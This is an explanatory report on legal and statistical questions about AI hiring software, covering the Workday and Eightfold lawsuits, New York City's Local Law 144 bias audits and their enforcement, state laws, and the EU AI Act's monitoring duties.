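On 16 May 2025 the judge provisionally approved a collective action, a lawsuit that people with similar claims can join by opting in. It covers people aged 40 and over and applications since 24 September 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is close to mere plausibility, and that approval only lets the plaintiffs send notices inviting others to join. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday is now asking the judge to break up the collective, as it may once both sides have gathered evidence.

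*Reply in Support of Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion* (Mobley, 2025) gives the best statement of the plaintiffs' position. They have to prove that older applicants did significantly worse, identify a particular practice and show that it caused the difference. All of this depends on statistics about the group, so the evidence is the same for every member. One applicant's qualifications are irrelevant to whether the software marks down older people as a group. Workday's main defence, that its scoring has a legitimate business justification, would also succeed or fail for all members at once.

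The plaintiffs also cite *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory test by promoting enough black candidates at a later stage to even out the totals. By that reasoning, discriminatory grading would still be unlawful even if recruiters advanced some of the older applicants with low grades. Judge Lin accepted much of this for the time being. She wrote that the applicants all allege they had to compete on an unequal footing, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

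Workday's best argument is that its customers handle applications so differently that the same low grade could end one application and make no difference to another. Some customers read every application, some look only at people recommended by someone they know, and others sort applicants into groups and reject a group at a time. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes the company's filings of 10 November 2026, in which Workday adds that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says that whether it acted as an employer's agent would have to be decided job by job.

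Mobley's case depends heavily on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together, because the company had left pay and promotion to the discretion of local managers. The Court added that applicants could sue as a group if an employer gave them all the same biased test. Mobley's case resembles both situations, because every applicant for a job takes the same test if a feature is switched on, but local managers choose whether to look at the result.

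The plaintiffs have the stronger side of this argument on Candidate Skills Match, partly because of how Workday described the product. It told the court in 2025 that customers buy the same "off the shelf" product, much as they would buy Microsoft Word. Pymetrics, by contrast, built a separate formula for each employer. An identical product can still affect older people differently from job to job. A posting that lists recently invented programming languages may lower their grades, and one that asks for long experience of running hospitals may raise them. But a statistician can measure these differences by sorting the postings into types.

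Grouping all three features together is harder to defend. A court could instead approve a separate group for each feature, limited to people who applied to employers that had it switched on. This would exclude some members, but the plaintiffs could then answer the objection about different builders and training data.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a nationwide class action, larger than the existing age collective, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Because such a class would include everyone who fits the description unless they opt out, the requirements are stricter, and the plaintiffs must show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The judge will hear the disputes over the class and the age collective on 9 March 2027.

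### Who has the evidence

To belong to the age collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by one of the features. Workday now argues that "there is no evidence" this happened to the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 who joined. In March 2025, when it was trying to stop the notices from going out, Workday told the court that recipients would have no way to determine whether its software had denied them a recommendation. Both statements may well be true, but the applicants lack evidence that Workday itself said they could not have.

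The plaintiffs sought records from Workday, but magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused them the two most useful sets on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The plaintiffs had trouble getting the applicants' data. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it controls, and Workday's contracts make each employer the owner of its applicants' records. The contracts let Workday release those records under a court order, but the magistrate judge found that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs could still subpoena the employers, but some of the employers they approached told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

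The other was Workday's bias tests. Workday states in its "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Its lawyers chose the data for those tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protects the tests. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising the tests, but the magistrate judge held that mentioning them outside court was not enough. Customers and applicants can therefore learn that Workday tested its software but not what it found. A vendor would find it harder to claim privilege for a test it ran for business reasons or submitted to a regulator, which gives vendors a reason to keep their results from regulators.

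The magistrate judge ordered Workday to hand over diversity reports about its own workforce, because Workday screens its own applicants with the same features. These reports may show what the company knew about possible disparities, but they will provide little evidence of what happened at other employers.

The court may hold Workday responsible for the effects of its software at hundreds of employers, but contracts that give employers ownership of the data leave Workday with no right to collect the records that would show those effects. Privacy is a good reason for these contracts, and they were probably not written with this lawsuit in mind. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate access to their scores and to the vendor's bias tests before they sign, because the subpoena may go to them.

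The plaintiffs' lawyers also caused some of the delay. They received Workday's customer list on 7 October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas to employers by mid-January, two days before their class motion was due. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". She questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people without help. The gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence are therefore partly due to how these lawyers ran the case, as well as to how hiring models are sold.

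| What the plaintiffs need to know | Who can tell them | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers switched a feature on, and when | Workday, employers | Few so far; Workday has supplied a customer list |
| Each applicant's grade | Employers, whose records sit on Workday's system | Hundreds of separate subpoenas |
| Each applicant's age | Applicants | Workday says the data produced contain no ages |
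| Who advanced | Employers | The same subpoenas |
| Results of Workday's bias tests | Workday's lawyers | Privilege |

### Estimating age and proving causation

Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. That is a serious gap in a case that began to attract thousands of members as an age discrimination case. American employers often ask applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form, but they seldom ask for age because asking exposes them to lawsuits.

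An expert could estimate age from the year of a degree. In an earlier age case against Google, which Judge Lin cited, the court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates to decide who should get a notice. The same estimates could be used for statistics, though the results would be less accurate. Suppose employers advance 10% of younger applicants and 7% of older ones, and one in ten people in each group labelled by graduation date belongs in the other. The people labelled younger would advance at a rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 7% = 9.7%, and those labelled older at 7.3%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Random errors like these make discrimination look smaller than it is, so a gap that still shows up would be good evidence.

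Even a clear gap would leave the question of cause. Workday says that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation for any group. If older applicants do badly at employers that use Candidate Skills Match, the reason could be the grades, the recruiters or the kind of jobs those employers offer. One way to separate these is to look at employers before and after they switched a feature on, and compare them with employers that never did. With invented figures:

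| | Under 40 who advanced | 40 and over who advanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A, feature off | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Employer A, feature on | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Employer B, same first period, feature off | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Employer B, same second period, feature off | 12% | 9% | 3 points |

The gap grew by three points at A and by one at B, where the feature did not change. If A's gap would otherwise have grown as much as B's, the feature accounts for about two of the three points. The calculation is simple, but it requires the date of the switch, the employers' results and the applicants' ages, and no single party has all three.

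Workday says the applicants' sworn statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down. Suppose that 10% of older applicants get an interview without the feature and only 5% with it. If the statements come from those who got no interview, they will describe rejection or silence in both groups, even though the feature halved the interview rate.

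The comparison somewhat weakens the inference that allowed the case to proceed in 2024. If four out of five of the employers in these statements had no feature switched on, a long series of rejections is weak evidence that a hiring model was involved. The comparison doesn't show whether the features made matters worse at the other fifth.

These are one side's arguments, and the judge has not ruled on them. Bot Mutiny, which relied on Workday's filings rather than the plaintiffs' motion, notes that those filings do not establish whether the software scored any particular applicant. According to Black Information Network, the plaintiffs argue that the software reproduces old biases because Workday trains it on employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. The network's account of the September motion gives no selection rates by race, sex or age.

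### Whether the recruiters really decide

Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject and can ignore any of the software's recommendations. Even if that is true of every employer, the software could still discriminate if recruiters tend to follow its recommendations.

Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (not the Wilson team that audited pymetrics) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 528 people online, who made 1,526 hiring decisions across 16 occupations. For each decision, participants read a job description and five résumés and picked three candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two white and two from one other group (black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth candidate was unqualified, to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and memberships of student or professional groups indicated race.

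The participants sometimes chose unaided and sometimes saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually written the recommendations to be neutral, moderately biased at about the level measured in real models, or severely biased. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased ones, they tended to favour whichever group the recommendations favoured. When the bias was severe, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Some people were swayed even though they rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant.

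The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link races with high or low status, before reading any résumés. Taking the test first made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype. This precaution takes little effort, but its effect is small compared with that of the recommendations.

A recruiter who overrides a model now and then leaves most of its bias in place. Suppose a model recommends 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. The recruiter advances 90% of the people it recommends and 10% of the rest:

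younger: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

older: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

The recruiter overrules the model in one case out of ten, which narrows the gap from ten points to eight and raises the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.84.

This experiment is good evidence against the general claim that human review makes a biased recommendation harmless. It is weaker evidence about Workday, because the participants were not recruiters with their own jobs at stake, the study was about race and not age, and nobody has shown that Candidate Skills Match has a bias for recruiters to follow. An employer with several hundred applicants may behave worse than these participants, who read all five résumés. If a recruiter sorts the list by grade and stops reading after the first thirty, the applicants further down never get the human decision that Workday describes.

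Employers could settle much of this by checking their own records for how often recruiters opened and advanced applications at each grade. If "low" applicants did as well as "strong" ones with similar experience, Workday's account would be right for that employer.

### One model at many employers

If a human recruiter misjudges an applicant, the next employer may judge them differently, but a shared hiring model can repeat its mistake at each employer that uses it.

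Suppose that 1,000 equally capable people each apply for the same kind of job at the same ten employers, and that each employer rejects 70% of them at the screening stage. If the employers judge independently, the chance that one applicant fails at all ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

so about 28 people get nowhere. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, they are in effect making one decision ten times, and 700 people get nowhere. Each employer passes 30% in both cases. None of them could tell the difference from its own figures, and neither could a yearly audit of any one employer.

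Real hiring markets fall between these extremes. Human recruiters read the same résumé and often share the same prejudices, so their decisions were never independent. Workday's customers also write different postings, which should make the grades vary more than in the example. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring where a market falls by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. In the example, that is 0.70 / 0.028, or 25. In the paper's experiments with several kinds of prediction, models trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people.

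Different vendors' systems can share errors too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services that recognise speech, images and the mood of a text. All the services got some of the same inputs wrong, and when one service improved, it seldom improved on those inputs. An applicant who moves from employers using one vendor to employers using another may therefore gain less than they would hope, although the study did not examine hiring systems.

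Employers also have reason to worry about this. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same ranking, even if it is more accurate than their previous methods. After the first firm hires from the top, the second chooses among the remaining applicants using the same ranking, so it cannot discover anyone the ranking underrated.

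Repeated rejection by one model would explain a history like Mobley's, but would not by itself make it discriminatory. The same hundred rejection emails could come from a model that consistently rated him a weak match for reasons unrelated to race, age or disability, or from one that scored him lower because his résumé lists Morehouse, a historically black college. To tell which, he would need at least to see the data the software had about him.

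### The Eightfold lawsuit and the right to see a file

A lawsuit filed in a California state court in January 2026 seeks that information for applicants by another route. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold, the vendor whose staff compared language models with their own product. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, the former head of the EEOC. The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold's software is subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law best known for letting people see and correct their credit records, and to a similar state law. They do not have to show that the software treats any group worse.

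The Act also covers reports that employers buy about job applicants. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must give the person a copy and a summary of their rights. If the person disputes something in the report, the company that compiled it must investigate. The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants beyond what is in their applications, scores them from zero to five on how likely they are to succeed, and sells the results without any of these protections. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses only what applicants submit or its customers provide.

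That denial concerns the main legal question, which resembles the one about Workday's role as an agent. The Act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold does that, it is much like a background-check company. If it only provides software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants, it may fall outside the law. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the Act could cover algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

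A win would give future applicants a report showing that software had scored them, which the people suing Workday lack. It would also let them correct mistakes, such as a missing qualification, while the job was still open. One person's report cannot reveal a disparity between groups, but thousands of applicants could begin to measure one without a subpoena if they pooled their reports and added their ages.

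How much applicants would see is uncertain. The Act lets people ask a reporting company for their file at any time, but Congress exempted "risk scores or predictors" from that right, and a rating of how likely someone is to succeed in a job looks much like a predictor. If the exemption applies, applicants would depend on the employer to send them the report before rejecting them, and an employer that regards the score as an ordinary feature of its own software is unlikely to think it has a report to send.

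## New York City's Local Law 144: a yearly audit in place of monitoring

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish the kind of figures that the people suing Workday are still trying to obtain. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using certain hiring models unless an independent auditor has calculated the models' impact ratios within the past year and the employer has posted a summary on its website. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial products.

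### Which hiring models the law covers

The law applies to software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, narrowed that phrase in its rules. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors.

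The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a model's score and a recruiter's impression equal weight. The employer itself judges how much weight the score carries, and it may be wrong. In the experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues described earlier, some participants followed biased recommendations that they had rated as unimportant. An employer can sincerely believe that its model is a minor factor when the model determines most decisions.

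The law also excludes simple rules that a person writes rather than derives from data, so iTutorGroup's age limit would not have needed an audit.

### What the auditor calculates

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out two ways to calculate impact ratios. If the model advances applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor uses each group's selection rate. If the model only gives scores, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

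The median is a lenient cut-off. In the first section's bell-curve example, if equal numbers of men and women applied, about 54% of the men and 46% of the women would score above the median for all applicants. The auditor would report an impact ratio of 0.85, even for the employer whose stricter cut-off gave an actual ratio of 0.69.

The calculations cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Including the combinations is an improvement on the audit of pymetrics, whose auditors had agreed not to examine them. But the auditor does not have to look at age, disability, religion or any other protected characteristic. Derek Mobley's age claim and Jill Hughes's disability claim against Workday both concern traits that the New York audit does not have to cover.

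The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning results from the model's actual use. Employers that use the same model can pool their data and share one audit, but an employer that has already used the model can rely on that audit only if it contributed its own results. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The summary must then explain why and describe where the data came from, according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*.

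These rules give the employer and the auditor a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they may exclude particular periods if they disclose it, and that the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the model or interprets the evidence. An auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The city does not let auditors guess an applicant's race or sex from a name, so applicants who did not state theirs are left out of the ratios and counted only in a total. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

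The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper therefore overstates this provision when it calls it a right to opt out.

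Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.50 for black women can publish the figure and keep using the model, and the law does not require it to investigate, repair or withdraw anything. The employer may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, and the published ratio would help someone who sued. An employer that uses a model without an audit faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, even if the model treats all groups equally.

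### How pooled figures mislead

The city's rules do not require separate figures for each job. The first section gave an example in which pooling two vacancies created a gap that existed in neither. Pooling can also reverse a gap. Suppose an employer uses one model to fill two kinds of job:

| Job | Men applying | Men advancing | Women applying | Women advancing | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
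| A | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 0.67 |
| B | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 165 (33%) | 1.65 |

Women advance at a lower rate than men in each job, and in job B at half the men's rate. Yet the pooled figures favour women, because most women applied for job A, where the model advanced a far larger share of applicants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women, the group with the highest pooled rate, and 0.20 / 0.33 = 0.61 for men. An employer that relied on these ratios and adjusted the model to help men would increase women's disadvantage in both jobs.

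An auditor could avoid it and still publish a single number. If women had advanced at the men's rate in each job, 250 of them would have advanced (0.60 × 400 + 0.10 × 100). Only 165 did, which gives a ratio of 165 / 250, or 0.66. This calculation uses the same counts as the city's audit, separated by job.

Pooling can hide disparities in practice. The overall ratio of 0.90 that Bommasani and colleagues found for black applicants would look acceptable in a published audit, yet 30.7% of those applicants had applied to at least one position that clearly failed the four-fifths rule. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that roughly 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the models had advanced black and Asian applicants to such positions at the most favoured group's rate.

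### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit and the notice, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly published an audit.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no hiring model, or because it has decided that its model's output doesn't carry enough weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply. Neither employer needs an audit, and from outside both look the same as one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". A missing notice is just as ambiguous, since an employer may send it by post or email. If the city required every large employer to state publicly whether it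 uses a covered tool, and if not, why not, investigators would at least have a statement to check.

The same discretion makes the published ratios hard to interpret. Ratios were above 0.8 in nearly all the audits the students found. The models may have been fair by that measure, or employers that saw poor draft results may have avoided publishing them by deciding that their recruiters didn't rely on the model heavily enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues raise the second possibility but could not test it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring models in general.

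As background to the low numbers, PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the city narrowed the original proposal, which would have covered most automated hiring tools, and that many employers do not record applicants' race and sex. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas, a maker of software for these audits, also criticise the law. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists problems with its metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. Broader requirements would presumably bring Eticas more business.

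The audits that did exist were of little use to applicants. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study of 391 employers, says in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

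DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public information line. They found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The city recorded most of the test calls under another subject or not at all.

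Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who don't get the notice have little reason to think a model was involved. Employers that ignore the law entirely are therefore the least likely to attract complaints. DCWP received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has since proved these violations, and some companies may have had more than one. DCWP had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise to help. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not detect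 employers that should have published one and didn't.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But relying on complaints gives it little way to know whether non-compliance is widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, use the technology office's experts, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the problems the Comptroller's staff had found.

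DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies against agencies like DCWP, advises clients to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. More investigators could establish which employers are breaking the law by disclosing nothing, but they could not make the audits cover age or force an employer to act on a bad impact ratio.

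### What other US laws require

California, Colorado and Connecticut have each chosen a different approach, and none of them has copied New York's compulsory audit.

| | Testing during use | Records | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly audit for sex and race or ethnicity | Published summary | No duty |
| California | No duty, but courts may consider it | Four years, including data from automated systems | No specific duty |
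| Colorado, from January 2027 | No duty | Three years, enough to show compliance | Wrong personal data; human review where commercially reasonable |
| Connecticut, notices from October 2027 | No duty, but courts may consider it | No duty in the sections on hiring tools | No duty in those sections |

The table covers duties specific to hiring models. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in all four places, and a court can order an employer to stop a discriminatory practice.

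California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, encourage testing indirectly. When an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it showed, and what the employer did about it. The court may also consider a lack of testing. This gives a careful employer a reason to test throughout the year and for every protected characteristic, including age. But the public sees the results only if there is a lawsuit and the employer either relies on them or fails to keep them privileged. Workday has so far kept its results privileged.

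Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone much further than Local Law 144 by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, but the state replaced the act before it took effect. The new law focuses on notices, records and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer that rejects someone with a hiring model's help will have thirty days to describe the model's role. The applicant can then ask for the model's name, version number and vendor, and the kinds and sources of personal data behind the result. Mobley had none of this information when he sued. The applicant can also have factual errors corrected and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to change the decision. She cannot demand a correction to the score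 itself, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. For example, if the model gives lower scores to everyone with a career break, and she did take one, she has no factual error to correct.

The Colorado law also addresses one cause of discrimination that appears after release, which is the vendor replacing the underlying model. A vendor must notify employers of any update likely to have a material effect on the model's output, and must keep version numbers and change logs for three years. The notice lets an employer know when to repeat its tests, though the law doesn't require it to run any. The law also doesn't expressly require employers to keep each applicant's score, which an investigator would need to find the people a faulty version rejected.

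Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the problem. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Applicants can still sue for discrimination. In those lawsuits, courts must divide the fault between the vendor and the employer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

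Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed in late May 2026, requires less. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires employers that start using a hiring model on or after 1 October 2027 to give applicants a written notice before the decision. The notice must state the model's trade name, its purpose, the personal data it will use and the sources of that data. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the law does not require risk assessments or impose internal governance duties. Under a separate provision, in force since October 2026, using a model is no defence to a discrimination complaint, and the state's human rights commission or a court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, much as in California.

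With some exceptions, the Connecticut statute also bars employers from asking for an applicant's age, date of birth or graduation date on an initial application form. Like the iTutorGroup settlement, this ban makes it harder to discriminate by age, but also harder to measure whether a model does.

### Whether a simple yearly audit is worth having

New York's audit has advantages over these alternatives. It is cheap because an auditor needs only a table of results and some division, not the source code. A small employer can share the cost with the vendor's other customers. Everyone uses the same formula, so a journalist or an applicant can compare two employers' figures, though only roughly, because the data and the periods covered differ. The figures are also public. Under the Justice Department's view of Title VII, applicants would need statistical evidence before they had access to the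 employer's files, and a published ratio is one of the few places they could get it. California, Colorado and Connecticut don't require employers to publish a ratio or even calculate one.

There is also a statistical reason for waiting a year. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply over twelve months, and 10% of the men and 7% of the women advance. The margin of error on that gap of three percentage points is

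1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 2.4 points

so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a single quarter, with 250 of each, the margin is about 4.9 points and the same gap could easily be luck. An employer that reacted to every quarterly figure would spend much of its time correcting random variation.

A yearly audit can come too late for applicants whom a faulty model rejects. Suppose an auditor finishes on 1 April and the vendor switches to a new language model two weeks later. The employer can rely on the old audit until the following April, unless the new version counts as a different tool, which the rules do not make clear. An applicant whom the new version wrongly rejects in April has at most 300 days to file a federal charge, so her deadline passes in February, before the next audit is due.

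The next audit may not reveal the fault either. If women advanced at the same 20% rate as men for nine months of the audited year and at only 14% for the last three, their yearly rate would be

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 14% = 18.5%

and the published ratio would be 0.93, although the current version's ratio is 0.70.

Most of these faults could be fixed inexpensively without complicating the audit. The city could require separate figures for each type of job and each version of the model, calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Some of these figures would be unreliable because the samples would be small, but an auditor could publish a margin of error with each figure or use the method that gave 0.66 above to combine similar jobs. Adding age and disability would be harder, because employers rarely ask about either and have good reasons not to.

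An employer could check its own results every month without waiting for the city to improve the rules. It could add each month's applicants to a running total and start a new total whenever the vendor changes the model. But Local Law 144 gives employers little incentive to do this. The monthly checks would not count as the required audit unless an independent auditor did them, and an employer that found a problem and left the model running would have created evidence against itself.

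## The EU AI Act: a duty to monitor and limits on the data needed

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, requires the vendor of a hiring model to monitor it for as long as anyone uses it, whereas New York City requires one audit a year. The vendor must also correct or withdraw the model if it breaks the Act's rules. These duties will apply to hiring models from 2 December 2027. But checking whether a model disadvantages ethnic minorities or disabled people requires recording which applicants belong to those groups, and European data-protection law generally forbids that.

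### Which hiring models the Act covers, and from when

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including software intended for recruitment or selection. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting programs as an example. A vendor can claim an exception for a tool that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a standard format. The exception does not cover tools that profile people, which means evaluating them automatically, for instance by predicting how well they will work. A model that scores applicants is therefore unlikely to qualify.

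The Act covers more than Local Law 144, which an employer can avoid by giving the model's score no more weight than a recruiter's impression. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a tool that materially influences a hiring decision can be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. A rule written by a person, like iTutorGroup's age limit, would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, though discrimination law would still apply to it.

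The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared since.

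The duties to monitor hiring models and report incidents do not take effect until December 2027, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a hiring model as high-risk do not apply before then. Some guides still give an earlier date. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains the articles on monitoring and incidents.

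Models released before that date may remain exempt for much longer, because the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type of model and not just the copies already sold, so a vendor that supplies a model to one employer in November 2027 can still sell it to others in 2030 without a monitoring plan. Employers that use the model appear to be exempt too. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

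### What vendors and employers must do after release

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Run a monitoring system based on a written plan (Article 72) | Vendor | Throughout the model's life |
| Monitor use, and suspend it if the model may threaten health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 26) | Employer | While using the model |
| Keep the model's automatic logs | Vendor and employer, for the logs each controls | At least six months |
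| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Vendor; the employer must alert it | Within 15 days of learning of it |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model (Article 20) | Vendor | As soon as it has reason to think the model breaks the Act |

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the vendor to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the model's performance. The data must be good enough to show whether the model still meets the Act's requirements, including those on managing risks to fundamental rights and on looking for bias. The vendor must therefore check for discriminatory results, but the article does not set a fairness measure, a minimum impact ratio or a frequency for the checks.

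The original Act required the Commission to settle some of this in a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced that with guidance, including a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. Vendors will then have three months to use it before the duties start. The European Parliament and Council argue that a voluntary template lets each vendor fit its monitoring to its own organisation. But it also allows vendors of similar models to measure different things, which would prevent anyone from comparing their results.

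A vendor also needs the employers' results, which it may never see. Article 72 refers to data that employers "may" provide but does not oblige them to provide it. The vendor's best way to get the results is through its instructions for use, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to monitor the model according to those instructions and, where relevant, inform the vendor. A vendor could tell each employer to calculate selection rates every month for each vacancy and send them back, but it could also write vaguer instructions if it would rather not know the results.

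The minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. Suppose a vendor switches to a new language model on 1 January and discovers in early November that it marks women down. If an employer keeps logs only for the minimum period, its oldest ones date from May. The vendor can correct the model, but nobody can use the logs to identify the women it wrongly rejected from January to April. Under California's four-year minimum, the employer would still have those records.

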